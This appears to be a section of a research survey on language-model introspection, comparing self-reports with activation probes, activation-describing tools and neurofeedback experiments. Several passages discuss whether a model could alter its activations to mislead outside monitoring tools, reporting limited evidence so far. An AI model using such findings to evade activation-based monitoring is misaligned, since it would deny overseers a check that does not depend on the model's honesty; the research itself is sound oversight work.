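A third party with access to the network can read the model's activations as well as watch its choices. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) compared models' reports with what a simple probe could read from their activations. Ferrara altered activations in eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. For comparison, some trials had no alteration, some had a random one, and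 some had a separate copy of the model judge from the visible text alone.

The main score is the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial (x) gets a higher detection rating than a randomly chosen unaltered one (y), with ties counting as half:

score = P(x > y) + ½ P(x = y)

A model that always gives the same answer produces only ties and scores 0.5. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the models scored about 0.5007. The probes correctly classified 95.8% of held-out cases in Qwen2.5 7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B at the altered layer, and made no errors in later layers. A version of Qwen trained to report such alterations got all 200 test trials right, so the task can be learned. Ferrara concludes that the information is in the activations but does not affect what the model says.

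The result is precise but narrower than Ferrara's claim that current open-weight models cannot introspect. The 11,216 pairs come from two models, and Qwen answered that nothing had changed on essentially every trial. More trials of the same kind would not show whether a different question would have changed its answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model also denied nearly everything until the prompt explained how detection might work. Mistral often gave answers that the software could not read. Ferrara reports that counting these as "no evidence" instead of leaving them out moved the pooled result by 32 times its own size and reversed its direction.

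Qwen's confidence was more informative than its answers, scoring 0.647 on the same measure. The model was less confident that nothing had changed when something had. This might be weak evidence that the model detected the alteration, or the alteration might have made it less certain of everything.

In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, a probe was also better than the model at identifying which sentence the researchers had altered. Running a probe takes far less compute than running a language model, so an outsider who can read activations seems to have the better method, and the model's report would fail Song and colleagues' definition. But the probe learned from hundreds of labelled trials, while the model had no examples. If that training counts as "special knowledge of the situation," the model may still have an advantage. Rubin and colleagues also warn that the model may not be using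 the features their probe found.

### Tools that put activations into words

A probe detects only the property its designer trained it to detect. Singh and colleagues discuss several tools that instead produce descriptions in ordinary language, as a self-report does. Patchscopes copies an activation into a new prompt in place of a word, such as the "x" in "Sure, I will tell you about x," and lets the model continue. Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

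Natural language autoencoders add a check that self-reports lack. One language model describes an activation in a passage of text, and another tries to rebuild the activation, h, from the text alone. The training rewards the pair for making the difference between the original and the rebuilt version small:

error = |h − h_rebuilt|²

If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation should be less accurate. But when a model outputs "I was thinking about tennis," no step in the conversation compares that sentence with the activation. Rebuilding the activation is an incomplete check, because a description can include a false detail that does not affect the rebuilt activation, and a good description of one activation does not explain how it led to an answer.

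A self-report takes only one question, is available to people who can't inspect the network's internals, and can in principle combine information from many layers and tokens. Outside tools are better suited to cases where the model has an incentive to give misleading answers, because they don't depend on those answers. They would lose this advantage if a model could alter its activations to mislead the tool.

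*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of control. Ji-An and colleagues had reported that models could push their activations in a chosen direction. But they let the models write new sentences, and a model can make its activations more "moral" by writing about kindness. Aoki and colleagues instead made the model repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, they gave it a score from 0 to 100, based on a probe for something like positive sentiment. They told the model only to make the score as high as possible.

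If the models had learned to control the state, their activations should have shifted in the direction the score rewarded. In the sentiment test at the middle layer, activations became more positive whether the scores rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or were random. Across four models and three kinds of probe, some differences were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

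The task is very demanding because the model has to discover a hidden rule from a string of numbers while writing the same words each time, so a model could know its own states well and still fail. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates the possible explanations further. A model that writes its own sentences may choose them using either earlier scores or access to its activations. If another model writes the sentences, the subject cannot choose them, but it might still change how it processes them. The paper reports limited control. So far, models seem to have little ability to evade tools that read their activations, although none of this evidence concerns the most capable models.

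### Whose states a model reports

Some objections to machine introspection would remain even if a model's report outperformed every outside method. Comșa and Shanahan consider the objection that no single subject lasts long enough to introspect. Anyone can give one model's conversation to another model, which will continue it as if it had been there from the start. In a sense, a new copy of the model begins at every turn. If the copy that reports a thought is not the copy that had it, the report seems to be about a different subject.

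They reply that one entity, the conversational agent, produces a single response, so they asked for the elephant sentence and the verdict on temperature in the same response. They add that human memory is also fallible and changes under social influence. Another reply is that introspection concerns present or very recent states, so it does not require a self that lasts from one day to the next. The state must cause the report in the right way, and cached activations can provide that causal link within a conversation whether or not we call the model the same subject throughout.

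A related objection is that a model can be wrong about whose state it is reporting. Philosophers have often held that introspection rules out this kind of mistake. Someone who feels a headache and says "I have a headache" can hardly be right that someone has a headache but wrong about who has it. Language models make mistakes that look similar. Claude accepted the word "bread" as its own when Lindsey had written it and planted the matching concept in the model. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama stored activations from a different request, and Llama used them to judge its answer.

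These examples mostly concern the past, which people also get wrong. A person can remember making a joke that a friend actually made, and philosophers have imagined someone who receives another person's memories and mistakes them for their own. But when a model reports a state that is active in its network as it answers, the state can only belong to that network.

The network may still represent more than one mood that a self-report could draw on. A model that talks with a cheerful user has to represent the user's mood, and a model that writes a story has to represent the moods of its characters. When asked how happy it is, the model might draw on its representation of the user's happiness and report it as its own. The report would be accurate about an activation, would depend on it through an internal path, and might contain information that no outsider could get from the text, but it would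 attribute the mood to the wrong subject. Martorell and Bianchi's happiness ratings could include errors of this kind. Researchers could test for them by having a cheerful user talk to a model instructed to be gloomy and checking which mood its rating follows.
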